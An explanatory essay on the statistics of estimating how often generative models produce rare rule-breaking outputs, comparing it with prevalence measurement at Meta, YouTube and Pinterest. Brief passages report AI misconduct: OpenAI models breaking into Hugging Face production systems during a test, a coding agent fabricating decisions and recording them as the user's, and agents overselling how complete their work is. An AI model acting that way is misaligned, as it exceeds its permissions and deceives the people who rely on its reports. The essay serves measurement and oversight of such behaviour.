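# Estimating how often a generative model produces rare harmful outputs in deployment

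## What is being estimated, and why can it not simply be counted?

Chatbots, coding agents and image generators run on generative models, programs that produce new text, code or pictures in response to a request. Developers write rules about what a model must not produce, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or a false claim to have finished a task, and train the model to follow them. The training mostly works, but it is hard to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use because failures are rare and models handle an enormous number of requests.

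*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The total is probably higher by now. That count covers only consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use the product. If each of the 18 billion messages gets one reply, and one reply in a million breaks a rule, ChatGPT would produce 18,000 rule-breaking replies a week, or about 2,600 a day. A user who sends the average 26 messages a week would get one about every 750 years.

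*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, which yield one harmful reply a day on average. A footnote in the paper treats that average as roughly equal to the probability of seeing at least one, but this holds only when the average is well below one. Here the probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass with no harmful reply. The average count is the useful number for most rules, but the chance of even one event matters more for the gravest failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI models that, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

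### The overall rate

A harmful output is one that breaks a written rule fixed before counting starts, whether or not anyone is later hurt. A judge applies the rule to each output. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort items into categories) or another language model. The judge's settings are part of the definition. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. A threshold of 0.5 could have raised their rates without any change in the models.

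The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the earlier turns of the conversation. The prompt distribution is how often each kind of prompt reaches the model in a given product and period. A tutoring app and a coding agent can run on the same model and share almost no prompts.

Even a single prompt can produce different outputs. A language model writes its reply in tokens (words or pieces of words) and normally picks each one at random according to probabilities it has computed, so it can refuse a request for a dangerous recipe 99 times and provide it the hundredth. The per-prompt risk is the probability that a new reply to a given prompt is harmful. Angell and colleagues call this query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

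The overall rate is the average of the per-prompt risk over the prompt distribution. Write D(x) for the share of traffic that consists of prompt x, and r(x) for the per-prompt risk of x. Then the overall rate R is

R = Σ D(x) · r(x), summed over all prompts x.

The quantity being estimated is the prevalence of harmful outputs, meaning the share of replies that contain one. Counting by conversation or by user would give a different number. For example, suppose 999 in 1,000 prompts are everyday requests, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a harmful output, and the remaining one is a request for forbidden content, which succeeds one time in a thousand. Weighted by their share of traffic, the everyday requests contribute 0.999 × 10⁻⁷ and the forbidden ones 0.001 × 10⁻³, for a total prevalence of about 1.1 in a million. The forbidden requests therefore produce about nine-tenths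 of the harmful outputs, although they make up only 0.1% of the traffic.

### Spread and concentrated risk

The same R can arise from very different distributions of risk across prompts. Risk is spread if every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, and concentrated if one prompt in 100,000 has a one-in-ten chance and the rest have none. Both cases give R = 10⁻⁶ and 18,000 harmful outputs a week. Someone who samples random prompts from the traffic and checks one reply to each cannot tell them apart, because every draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful either way.

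Sampling replies to the same prompt repeatedly shows the difference between spread and concentrated risk. When risk is spread, any prompt can produce a bad reply, but the model's randomness means it appears only once in a million tries. Methods for this case use importance sampling, which makes the bad reply to a given prompt artificially common and then corrects the estimate for that change. When risk is concentrated, a million replies to a randomly chosen prompt would almost certainly include no bad ones, while a few dozen replies to a dangerous prompt would reveal the problem. The evaluator then has to find the dangerous prompts, or infer how bad the worst ones are from the worst seen so far.

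Real models seem to show some of both. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk often sits in the few prompts most likely to elicit a harmful output, but also that low probabilities can add up over many queries until a harmful output becomes likely somewhere. To test how widespread the small risks are, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five open-weight models. For each request, they first took one reply under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random replies.

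| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So among requests for harmful material, a low but non-zero risk per prompt is common, and a test that takes one reply per request misses most of it. I would not extend this to everyday prompts, which the experiment did not include. The right-hand column is also sensitive to the judge's errors, since one false alarm in 10,000 replies is enough to move a request into it.

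### Counting a sample

The simplest way to estimate R is direct sampling, also called direct Monte Carlo. An evaluator draws n replies at random from the traffic, has the judge label each one, and divides the number of harmful replies, k, by n. The method also works for a single prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes generating independent replies to one fixed prompt and taking the fraction that show the event, which estimates r(x) rather than R.

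Another sample of the same size, n, would contain a somewhat different number of harmful outputs, k. When harmful outputs are rare and the draws are independent, k varies by about √k, so the estimate k/n has a standard error of about √k/n, which is 1/√k of the estimate itself. Relative precision therefore depends on how many harmful outputs the sample contains, and even a huge sample with only four of them has a relative error of about 50%. Independence also matters, because an evaluator learns much less from a thousand replies in one user's long session than from a thousand replies to a thousand users.

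The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down at small counts. For k of three or fewer its lower end falls below zero, and for k = 0 it shrinks to a single point at zero, as if an empty sample had proved the event impossible. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the Wilson interval for direct sampling instead, which contains the rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. For rare events its ends lie close to

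(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 · √(k + 0.96)) / n.

If a million replies are judged and five are found harmful, the estimated rate is 5 per million, with an interval from about 2.1 to 11.7 per million. Even with that many replies judged, the top of the interval is more than five times the bottom.

### How many replies it takes

The sample often contains no harmful outputs. Dorman and colleagues note that when the model assigns the event a small enough probability, a direct estimate "will almost certainly give zero". A zero still carries information, and a short derivation shows how much.

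If the true rate is R, one reply is clean with probability 1 − R, and n independent replies are all clean with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−nR) for small R. A completely clean sample has a 5% chance of occurring when e^(−nR) = 0.05, which gives nR = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, or about 3. After n clean replies, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful output with a probability above 95%.

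Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to about 100,000 conversations, where a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one event. Safety test sets are usually far smaller, with hundreds to thousands of queries according to Jones and colleagues. If 1,000 queries produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, which at 18 billion replies a week would allow up to 54 million harmful outputs weekly. That bound holds only if the prompts are a random sample of real traffic, which benchmark prompts are not.

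To show that the rate of harmful replies is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million replies with no harmful ones. If one reply is harmful, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million. A model that meets this limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is one in two million, the chance that all 3 million replies are harmless is e^(−1.5), or only 22%.

Measuring the rate costs much more than bounding it. A standard error of 10% means 1/√k = 0.1, so k must be about 100, and at one in a million 100 harmful outputs take about 100 million replies. The 95% interval then still runs about 20% either way. Each tenfold drop in the rate multiplies the sample by ten:

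| True rate | Harmful outputs in 18 billion replies | Clean replies needed to bound the rate at this level (95%) | Replies needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 million | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 18,000 | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,800 | 30 million | 1 billion |

### Three obstacles

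The first obstacle is that practical samples contain too few events. A sample of 100 million replies is under 1% of a week's ChatGPT traffic in 2025, but each reply has to be judged, and before release the developer also has to generate it. OpenAI has gone further than most with deployment simulation, which uses an unreleased model to regenerate replies to real past conversations and so forecast its rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method in full. In its summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI reports about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5-series models and does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 18 billion messages a week, a behaviour exactly at that limit would occur 90,000 times a week.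 A behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages would have about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that direct evaluation in general loses resolution where the behaviour is most severe.

The second reason harmful outputs can't simply be counted is that whoever or whatever labels them will make mistakes. People would need about 800 working years to label 100 million replies at one minute each, so a model has to do most of the labeling. When the true rate is one in a million, a model that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless replies produces ten false alarms for every real case.

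The third is the prompt distribution, which is private and keeps changing. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, acknowledge that labs usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI's own view is partial too, because its simulations drew only on ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models. Usage also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, and that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The share of messages that involve images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Each such shift alters D(x), which can change R even if the model stays the same. In the concentrated case above, if dangerous prompts went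 from one in 100,000 to two, the rate would double, and a measurement from the month before would be half the new rate.

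## How do social media platforms measure prevalence?

Social media companies were estimating small rates in huge volumes of content several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their rules prohibit hate speech, nudity, terrorist propaganda and other material, but some content that breaks the rules still reaches an audience. The most obvious figure to publish, the amount of content removed, is hard to interpret because it rises both when users post more violating material and when detection improves.

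Facebook also published a proactive rate, the share of removed content that its systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%. Facebook (2021) conceded that the rate leaves out content the company failed to catch, so a platform could have a 97% rate whether it missed a few posts or millions.

User reports are also incomplete. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's daily measurement system. They note that people under-report many harms, that some users seek out banned material and won't report it, and that rare categories receive too few reports to track. Pinterest's estimates of what users saw correlate only weakly with its confirmed user reports.

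The alternative is to sample what people see. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as the share of all content views that are views of violating content. Hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes therefore counts for far more than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in air. People may see a violating post before Facebook detects it, while it waits for review, after a reviewer wrongly clears it, or because nobody ever notices it. A sample of views can include all four cases, but a count of removals covers at most the first two.

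### What Meta and YouTube publish

Meta estimates prevalence separately for each of its main policies on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes the procedure. Meta draws a sample of views, either at random or by strata (groups of content sampled separately). At least two people label each sampled item, and a third settles disagreements. The sampling frame covers the parts of the apps that account for more than 90% of views, but not every language.

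Meta gives only an upper bound for the rarest violations. In 2019, terrorism and child nudity and sexual exploitation were both too rare for Facebook's standard method, so *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* gave a bound of 3 views in 10,000 for each category. At the end of 2021, the bound for terrorist propaganda on Facebook was 5 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 6,000 randomly drawn views with no violations would support that bound, so the true rate could be far lower.

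YouTube publishes a single figure, the violative view rate, that covers nearly all its rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explain that reviewers check a sample of viewed videos, from which the company estimates the share of views that went to violating videos. The figure excludes spam and any livestreams that have not become on-demand videos. Its 95% interval accounts for sampling error but not reviewers' mistakes.

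The values below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Platform and rule | Earlier share of views | Later share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
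| YouTube, all rules except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

These rates, around one in a thousand, are high enough for ordinary sampling to work. If YouTube sampled views purely at random, an interval of 0.63–0.72% would correspond to about 130,000 reviewed views. YouTube's rate fell about eightfold over seven years, mostly before the end of 2019.

Meta credits the drop in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and attributes the rise in graphic content to real-world events. The first explanation needs some caution because Meta may have changed how it measures nudity in the same months that it changed how it removes it. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would also help measure prevalence from the next reports onward.

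### How Pinterest steers its sample

Pinterest's system is the best documented of the three. For a given day, it estimates

θ = Σ Cⱼ · Yⱼ / Σ Cⱼ, summed over all items j that anyone viewed that day.

Cⱼ is the number of views item j received, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The result is an exposure-weighted prevalence, in which an item with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as an item with one.

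If θ is 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains about ten violating ones, and the estimate has a relative error of about 32%. Pinterest wants a usable figure every day, so it draws suspicious items more often than their views alone would justify. Each item gets a sampling weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν · (sⱼ^γ + ε).

The risk score sⱼ comes from the models Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the sampling. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so the weight is close to views times risk score. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a score near zero can enter the sample. New items without a score get a substitute value, such as the day's median. The probability pⱼ of picking item j on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

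A sample drawn this way contains far too many violations, and the estimator has to undo that. Pinterest uses the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, which builds on work that the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943:

estimate of θ = Σ (C · Y / p) / Σ (C / p), summed over the items drawn.

Dividing by p means that an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much each time it is sampled. Importance sampling of a model's replies uses the same correction.

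Suppose a platform showed only four items in a day:

| Item | Views | Risk score | Views × score | Draw probability | Breaks the rule? | Views ÷ draw probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.05 | 400 | 0.4 | No | 20,000 |
| B | 1,250 | 0.16 | 200 | 0.2 | No | 6,250 |
| C | 500 | 0.40 | 200 | 0.2 | No | 2,500 |
| D | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.2 | Yes | 1,250 |

The true prevalence is 250 out of 10,000 views, or 2.5%. The platform doesn't know this, because it learns whether an item breaks the rule only after drawing and labeling it. Suppose it makes five draws, returning each item to the pool, and gets A, A, B, C and D. Only D breaks the rule, so the unweighted estimate is one in five, or 20%. After reweighting, the draws total 20,000 + 20,000 + 6,250 + 2,500 + 1,250 = 50,000. D accounts for 1,250 of that, so the estimate is 1,250 / 50,000 = 2.5%.

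This estimate exactly equals the true prevalence because the draws happened to match their probabilities. If the sample had contained A twice, B once and D twice, the estimate would have been 2,500 / 48,750, or 5.1%. About a third of all five-draw samples contain no D and give an estimate of zero. Sampling by views alone would be worse, as 88% of samples would miss D.

### Why the risk score is never a label

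In the example, a platform that treated every score of 0.4 or more as a violation would count C as well as D and report 7.5%, three times the true figure. Its figure would also change whenever engineers updated the scoring model. More seriously, the scores come from the enforcement models, and prevalence is supposed to include violations those models miss. The platform would never count a violating item with a low score. In Pinterest's design, that item can still be sampled, and it gets a large weight if it is.

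A bad score therefore makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Dobi and colleagues tested this on 300,000 synthetic items, of which 0.5% broke the rule. Most items had ten views or fewer, and a small minority had very many. Scores averaged 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for harmless ones. The researchers drew 500 samples of 10,000 items each, then repeated the exercise with scores that separated the two groups less well. The average error never exceeded 0.3% of the true value. The 95% interval became 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with badly degraded ones.

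A separate language model that can read both images and text labels the sample, following a written version of the policy. Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's results with majority votes of three human reviewers, and after launch it keeps sending a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers. The model's mistakes, mainly false alarms, bias the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that the switch from human review made labeling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper at comparable quality. Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly and now does so daily.

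### Effective sample size

Steering the sample has a cost. With Pinterest's production settings, views divided by draw probability works out to be proportional to one over the risk score, so a low-scoring item counts for much more than a high-scoring one. If a few draws count for nearly everything, the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size,

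ESS = (Σ a)² / Σ a², where a is views divided by draw probability for each draw.

When all draws have equal weight, ESS equals the number of draws. In the example above, ESS is 50,000² divided by the sum of the five squared weights, or about 2.95, so by this measure the five draws are equivalent to roughly three equally weighted ones.

The synthetic tests show when this becomes a problem. With γ = 0, which means sampling by views alone, 0.5% of the sampled items were violations. With γ = 1, the share rose to 1.9% and the interval became about 46% narrower. This is close to the 1/√k rule, under which nearly four times as many violations should roughly halve the error. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but ESS fell to 8% of the draws. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but ESS fell to about 1% of the draws and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at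 γ = 1. At that setting, an item with a score of 0.1 counts 10,000 times as much as one with a score of 1, and a handful of such items dominated every estimate.

ESS alone is a poor guide to precision, though. At γ = 1, ESS was only 43% of the draws, yet the estimate was much more precise than under sampling by views, where ESS is 100%. When the researchers degraded the scores, the intervals widened but ESS barely changed. The formula uses only the weights, not the number of violations in the sample, so Pinterest's dashboards show that number next to ESS.

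In production, the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week relative change of 5% to 6.5%. The risk score would also help at much lower rates, but the sample would still have to be large. At one violation per million views, a 10% standard error requires 100 million draws. An elevenfold increase in the share of violations would cut that to about 9 million, which would take Pinterest's pipeline nine days at its rate of a little over a million items a day.

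### The company writes the rule

Critics can object to these metrics because the company decides what counts as a violation. Looser rules would lower prevalence even if the posts stayed the same, and stricter rules would raise it. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025 and the violative view rate rose slightly as a result.

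Measured prevalence can change because reviewers label content differently, even when the rule stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in graphic content on Facebook to better training for the people who label samples. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta again cited reviewer training, along with changes in the review process. If Meta is right, the earlier figures were too low, by about a third in the Instagram case.

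A company can answer part of this objection by recording every change and relabeling old samples under the new rule. Pinterest keeps versions of its policies and the judge's instructions, and periodically relabels older content so that the figures stay comparable. This makes a trend more credible, but it doesn't show whether the rule was sensible. In 2018, Facebook appointed an advisory group of seven academics, which suggested checking reviewers' decisions against users' own reading of the rules. Plumb (2019) explains in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* that Facebook rejected this as a meaningful standard because its research found that users often don't know or understand the rules.

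### Averages and concentrated exposure

Prevalence can be low even when some people see a lot of violating content. If 1,000 people each view 1,000 items and prevalence is 0.1%, there are 1,000 violating views. Everyone might have seen one, or ten people might have seen a hundred each. Dobi and colleagues propose also measuring user reach, the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating item, but they leave it to future work because it requires data on individual users. Their system can already break prevalence down by country, by the age of the content and by where in the app people saw it, all from one daily sample. Facebook's advisory group asked for similar breakdowns in 2019, and Plumb, who led Facebook's product policy research, replied that the company's stratified sampling might not allow them.

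The group also wanted to know the share of posts that break the rules, not just the share of views. A sample of views is a bad basis for estimating this. It excludes posts that nobody saw and can miss posts that Facebook removes early, and views are so unevenly spread across posts that the estimate would be very uncertain. Facebook concluded that it would need a separate measurement effort.

A percentage also leaves out the total number of violating views. YouTube declined to give that total when it first released its violative view rate, arguing that a percentage put the problem in context, the NZ Herald reported. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, objected to Facebook's first hate-speech estimate. It wanted to know how many items users had flagged, including those on which Facebook took no action, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook offers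 up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence* (2020). That count would show more about how Facebook treats complaints, although user reports are a weak guide to what people see.

### What outside reviewers checked

Facebook's advisory group included specialists in law, psychology, criminology and economics. Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they wrote their report, so that the payment could not depend on the conclusions, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019). The group considered the metrics reasonable and similar to those governments use to measure crime, according to Plumb's summary, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). It also judged Facebook's checks on its reviewers well designed, "if executed as described".

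That condition matters because the group had no access to user data and did not audit the labels. It saw confidential descriptions of the methods and could question the engineers who built them. Two of its 15 recommendations would have let outsiders examine more than the group could. It asked Facebook to publish accuracy rates, and the company replied that reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts. It also asked Facebook to release anonymized or aggregated data behind the metrics, which the company promised to explore.

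The accounting firm Ernst & Young later examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. In an opinion Meta published in May 2022, the firm concluded that the metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects" under Meta's own criteria. It explicitly gave no assurance about the policies or about how Meta identified and labeled violations. The opinion is therefore good evidence that Meta had working controls and calculated the metrics correctly, but weak evidence that the prevalence figures were accurate. If reviewers routinely judged hate speech to be acceptable, the reported prevalence would be too low even if the calculation was correct.

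*Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* (Woods, 2026) cites an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, that 100 channels publishing what it classifies as hate speech will earn about $13.3 million from advertising in 2026. Woods complains that hardly anyone outside YouTube can check such sums. The estimate concerns revenue and uses a different definition of hate speech, so it doesn't contradict a violative view rate below 0.1%. But the published rate doesn't show how much of that material YouTube's reviewers would count as violating its policies.

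Pinterest has published its formulas and the full settings of its simulation, so anyone can rerun the synthetic tests. It keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, citing legal and regulatory obligations, and reports its production results only as ratios and relative changes.

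## What changes when content is generated on request?

A platform estimates prevalence from how many views each item had and whether the item breaks a rule. A chatbot's reply usually has one viewer, and if the same user asks again, one reply can break a rule when the other doesn't. So almost every term in the platform definition of prevalence has to change.

### Items, views and viewers

A harmful post exists before most of its viewers arrive, so a platform can find it, remove it and prevent the remaining views. A model writes each reply only when someone asks for it, so the developer has no existing set of harmful replies to remove. The developer can run a filter that blocks a harmful reply before the user sees it, but deleting a past reply from the logs doesn't stop the model from writing it again.

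If each reply has one viewer, Pinterest's formula reduces to harmful replies divided by all replies. Sampling is then simpler because no viral item can dominate the estimate, but views are less closely tied to harm. Facebook justified counting views by arguing that content causes harm "by being seen". But someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison can use the instructions to injure people who have never used the chatbot, even if the reply is read only once. A coding agent can delete a database without anyone reading its output.

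The viewer has also often asked for the content. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. User complaints are therefore likely to be an even weaker guide for chatbots than for platforms. Approval doesn't show that a conversation was harmless either, since ratings were above average even where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values or judgment, often with signs of regret.

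Finally, a post that breaks a rule will keep breaking it unless the rule changes, whereas a prompt has only some probability of producing a harmful reply each time it is run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). A judge labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

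Some of that variation came from the judge, since 5% to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero, where the replies should barely differ. Unclear rules probably contributed too. Labels were unstable for 89% of 112 copyright-related requests, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. The models' own randomness also mattered, because labels changed more often at higher temperatures.

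### What to count, and per what

A rate needs an event to count and a unit to count it in. Each combination in this table answers a different question:

| Unit | Harmful request | Harmful reply | Harmful reply the user didn't want | Actual injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | How much of the traffic asks for forbidden material? | How often does the output break a rule? | How often does it break one unasked? | How much injury does each additional reply cause? |
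| Conversation | How many chats include an attempt? | How many chats go wrong at some point? | How many innocent chats go wrong? | How many chats lead to injury? |
| User per week | How many people try? | How many people get harmful material? | How many people get it against their wishes? | How many users come to harm, or cause it? |
| Agent task | How many jobs have a harmful purpose? | How many jobs include a rule-breaking output? | How many ordinary jobs go wrong? | How many jobs do real damage? |

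The rate of harmful requests measures what users are trying to do, so it could be the same for a model that refused all of them and a model that granted all of them. The rate of harmful replies measures how often the product fails, whether or not the user asked for the harmful content. Counting only the harmful replies that users did not ask for picks out failures such as a false claim to have run a search, which hardly any user would request. This count omits cases where someone asks for a weapon recipe and gets it, so it would be a poor measure of danger to third parties.

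Injury matters most, but it is hard to count from conversation logs, partly because the victim may not be the user. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found distorted actions of this kind in 0.018% of 1.5 million conversations, and users who had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, since someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

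The choice of unit matters because harmful replies can be concentrated among a few users, as violating views can on a platform. In the earlier ChatGPT example, the 18,000 harmful replies a week would reach about one user in 39,000 if each went to a different person, but about one in 389,000 if each affected user received ten.

Some harm is also hard to see in a single reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary until someone reads them alongside earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation. A judge given only the last message would pass the reply. Even a judge given the whole conversation could miss a warning sign in another conversation from the day before. For these cases, the natural unit of measurement is therefore a user over some period.

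### Why severity needs separate rates

A combined rate of harmful outputs counts a crude insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one each. Suppose a model produces 100 minor violations and one grave one per million replies, and its successor produces 50 minor and five grave. The combined rate falls from 101 to 55 per million, which looks like a large improvement, even though grave violations are five times as common.

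Weighting each violation by its harm would solve this if the weights were known. In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, defined total impact as views multiplied by the impact of each view. Schultz conceded that the company couldn't compare the impact of different harms numerically, so it sorted them into categories and ranked those. Violations of the same rule could rank differently; for example, a nude photo posted to humiliate a former partner ranked above other nude photos.

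AI developers face the same difficulty and can also use tiers. Sharma and colleagues rate a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs from mild, such as leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected, to severe, such as confirming the user's delusion about a government plot. They found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations.

Deciding which failures are severe still requires a written rule. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, and its judge rated misconduct as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. In one session, after its questions to the user returned blank answers, an agent invented a dozen decisions and recorded them as the user's own. The user noticed and the agent's file was reverted, so the damage was small, but the case still counted as severe because the fabrication was blatant. Flagrant misconduct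 is worth tracking as a warning about the model, but an estimate of damage would need to count it separately from misconduct with serious consequences. In the public dataset that supplied part of the sample, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, meaning misleading claims about how complete or well tested the work was.

Splitting the count by severity leaves fewer events for each estimate, which makes the estimates less precise. The tier that matters most will usually have the fewest events, so it will need the largest sample.

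### Risky and ordinary prompts

Platform prevalence already depends on what users post. The rate for a generative model depends on users more directly, because their requests decide which of its weaknesses come into play. With prompts split into risky and ordinary ones, like the forbidden and everyday requests in the earlier example, the sum over all prompts shortens to two terms. If q is the share of prompts that are risky, f the failure rate on those and g the failure rate on the rest, then

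R = q · f + (1 − q) · g.

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of risky prompts and 0.001% of ordinary ones. If 0.1% of prompts are risky, then per 100,000 prompts the risky ones produce 2 harmful replies and the ordinary ones about 1, for a total of about 3. If the risky share rises to 0.5%, the risky prompts produce 10 and the total rises to about 11, so the rate nearly quadruples even though the model hasn't changed.

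Now suppose the developer releases a new model that halves both failure rates. These are the harmful replies per 100,000 for each combination:

| Model | 0.1% risky prompts | 0.5% risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old: fails on 2% of risky and 0.001% of ordinary prompts | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| New: fails on 1% of risky and 0.0005% of ordinary prompts | 1.5 | 5.5 |

If the risky share rose when the new model was released, the measured rate would go from 3 to 5.5. Anyone who saw only those two numbers would think the new model was worse.

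Rates can vary widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. A company whose customers mostly write code could therefore report a much lower rate than one whose customers mostly want relationship advice, even if both used the same model.

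### Separating the model from its users

The remedy is to compare both models on the same mix of prompts, which statisticians call standardisation. Reading down a column of the table makes this comparison, and the new model has half the old one's rate whichever mix the evaluator picks. Health statisticians standardise by age because a country with many old people can have a higher rate of heart disease than its neighbour even if its rate is lower at every age.

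We can use the same figures to divide the rise of 2.5 per 100,000 between the two changes. If the prompt mix changes first, it adds 8 and the new model then takes away 5.5. If the model changes first, it takes away 1.5 and the new prompt mix then adds 4. Neither order is more correct, so a common solution is to average each change's contribution across the two orders, which attributes +6 to the prompt mix and −3.5 to the model.

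Deployment simulation standardises in this way when the old and new models answer the same past conversations. Williams and colleagues' figures for sexual content show why this can matter. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate in real ChatGPT traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. But the failure rate on OpenAI's fixed set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, and the simulation also predicted a fall.

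A change in what people asked for could explain this, but so could differences between the simulation and the real product, or a set of difficult prompts that no longer resembled real requests. Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of the prompts for GPT-5.4 by having the model answer conversations from before and after its release in the same simulated environment. In the most affected of 20 categories, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. The mix of prompts can also change without a release, and rates in ChatGPT changed considerably even while one model was in service.

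Standardisation only works for prompts that appear in both populations. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) sets out a general version of the method and therefore restricts the comparison to a shared set of inputs. If a new model can edit video and the old one couldn't, last year's conversations contain no video requests on which to compare the two models. OpenAI describes users' adaptation to new abilities as a major concern for its forecasts.

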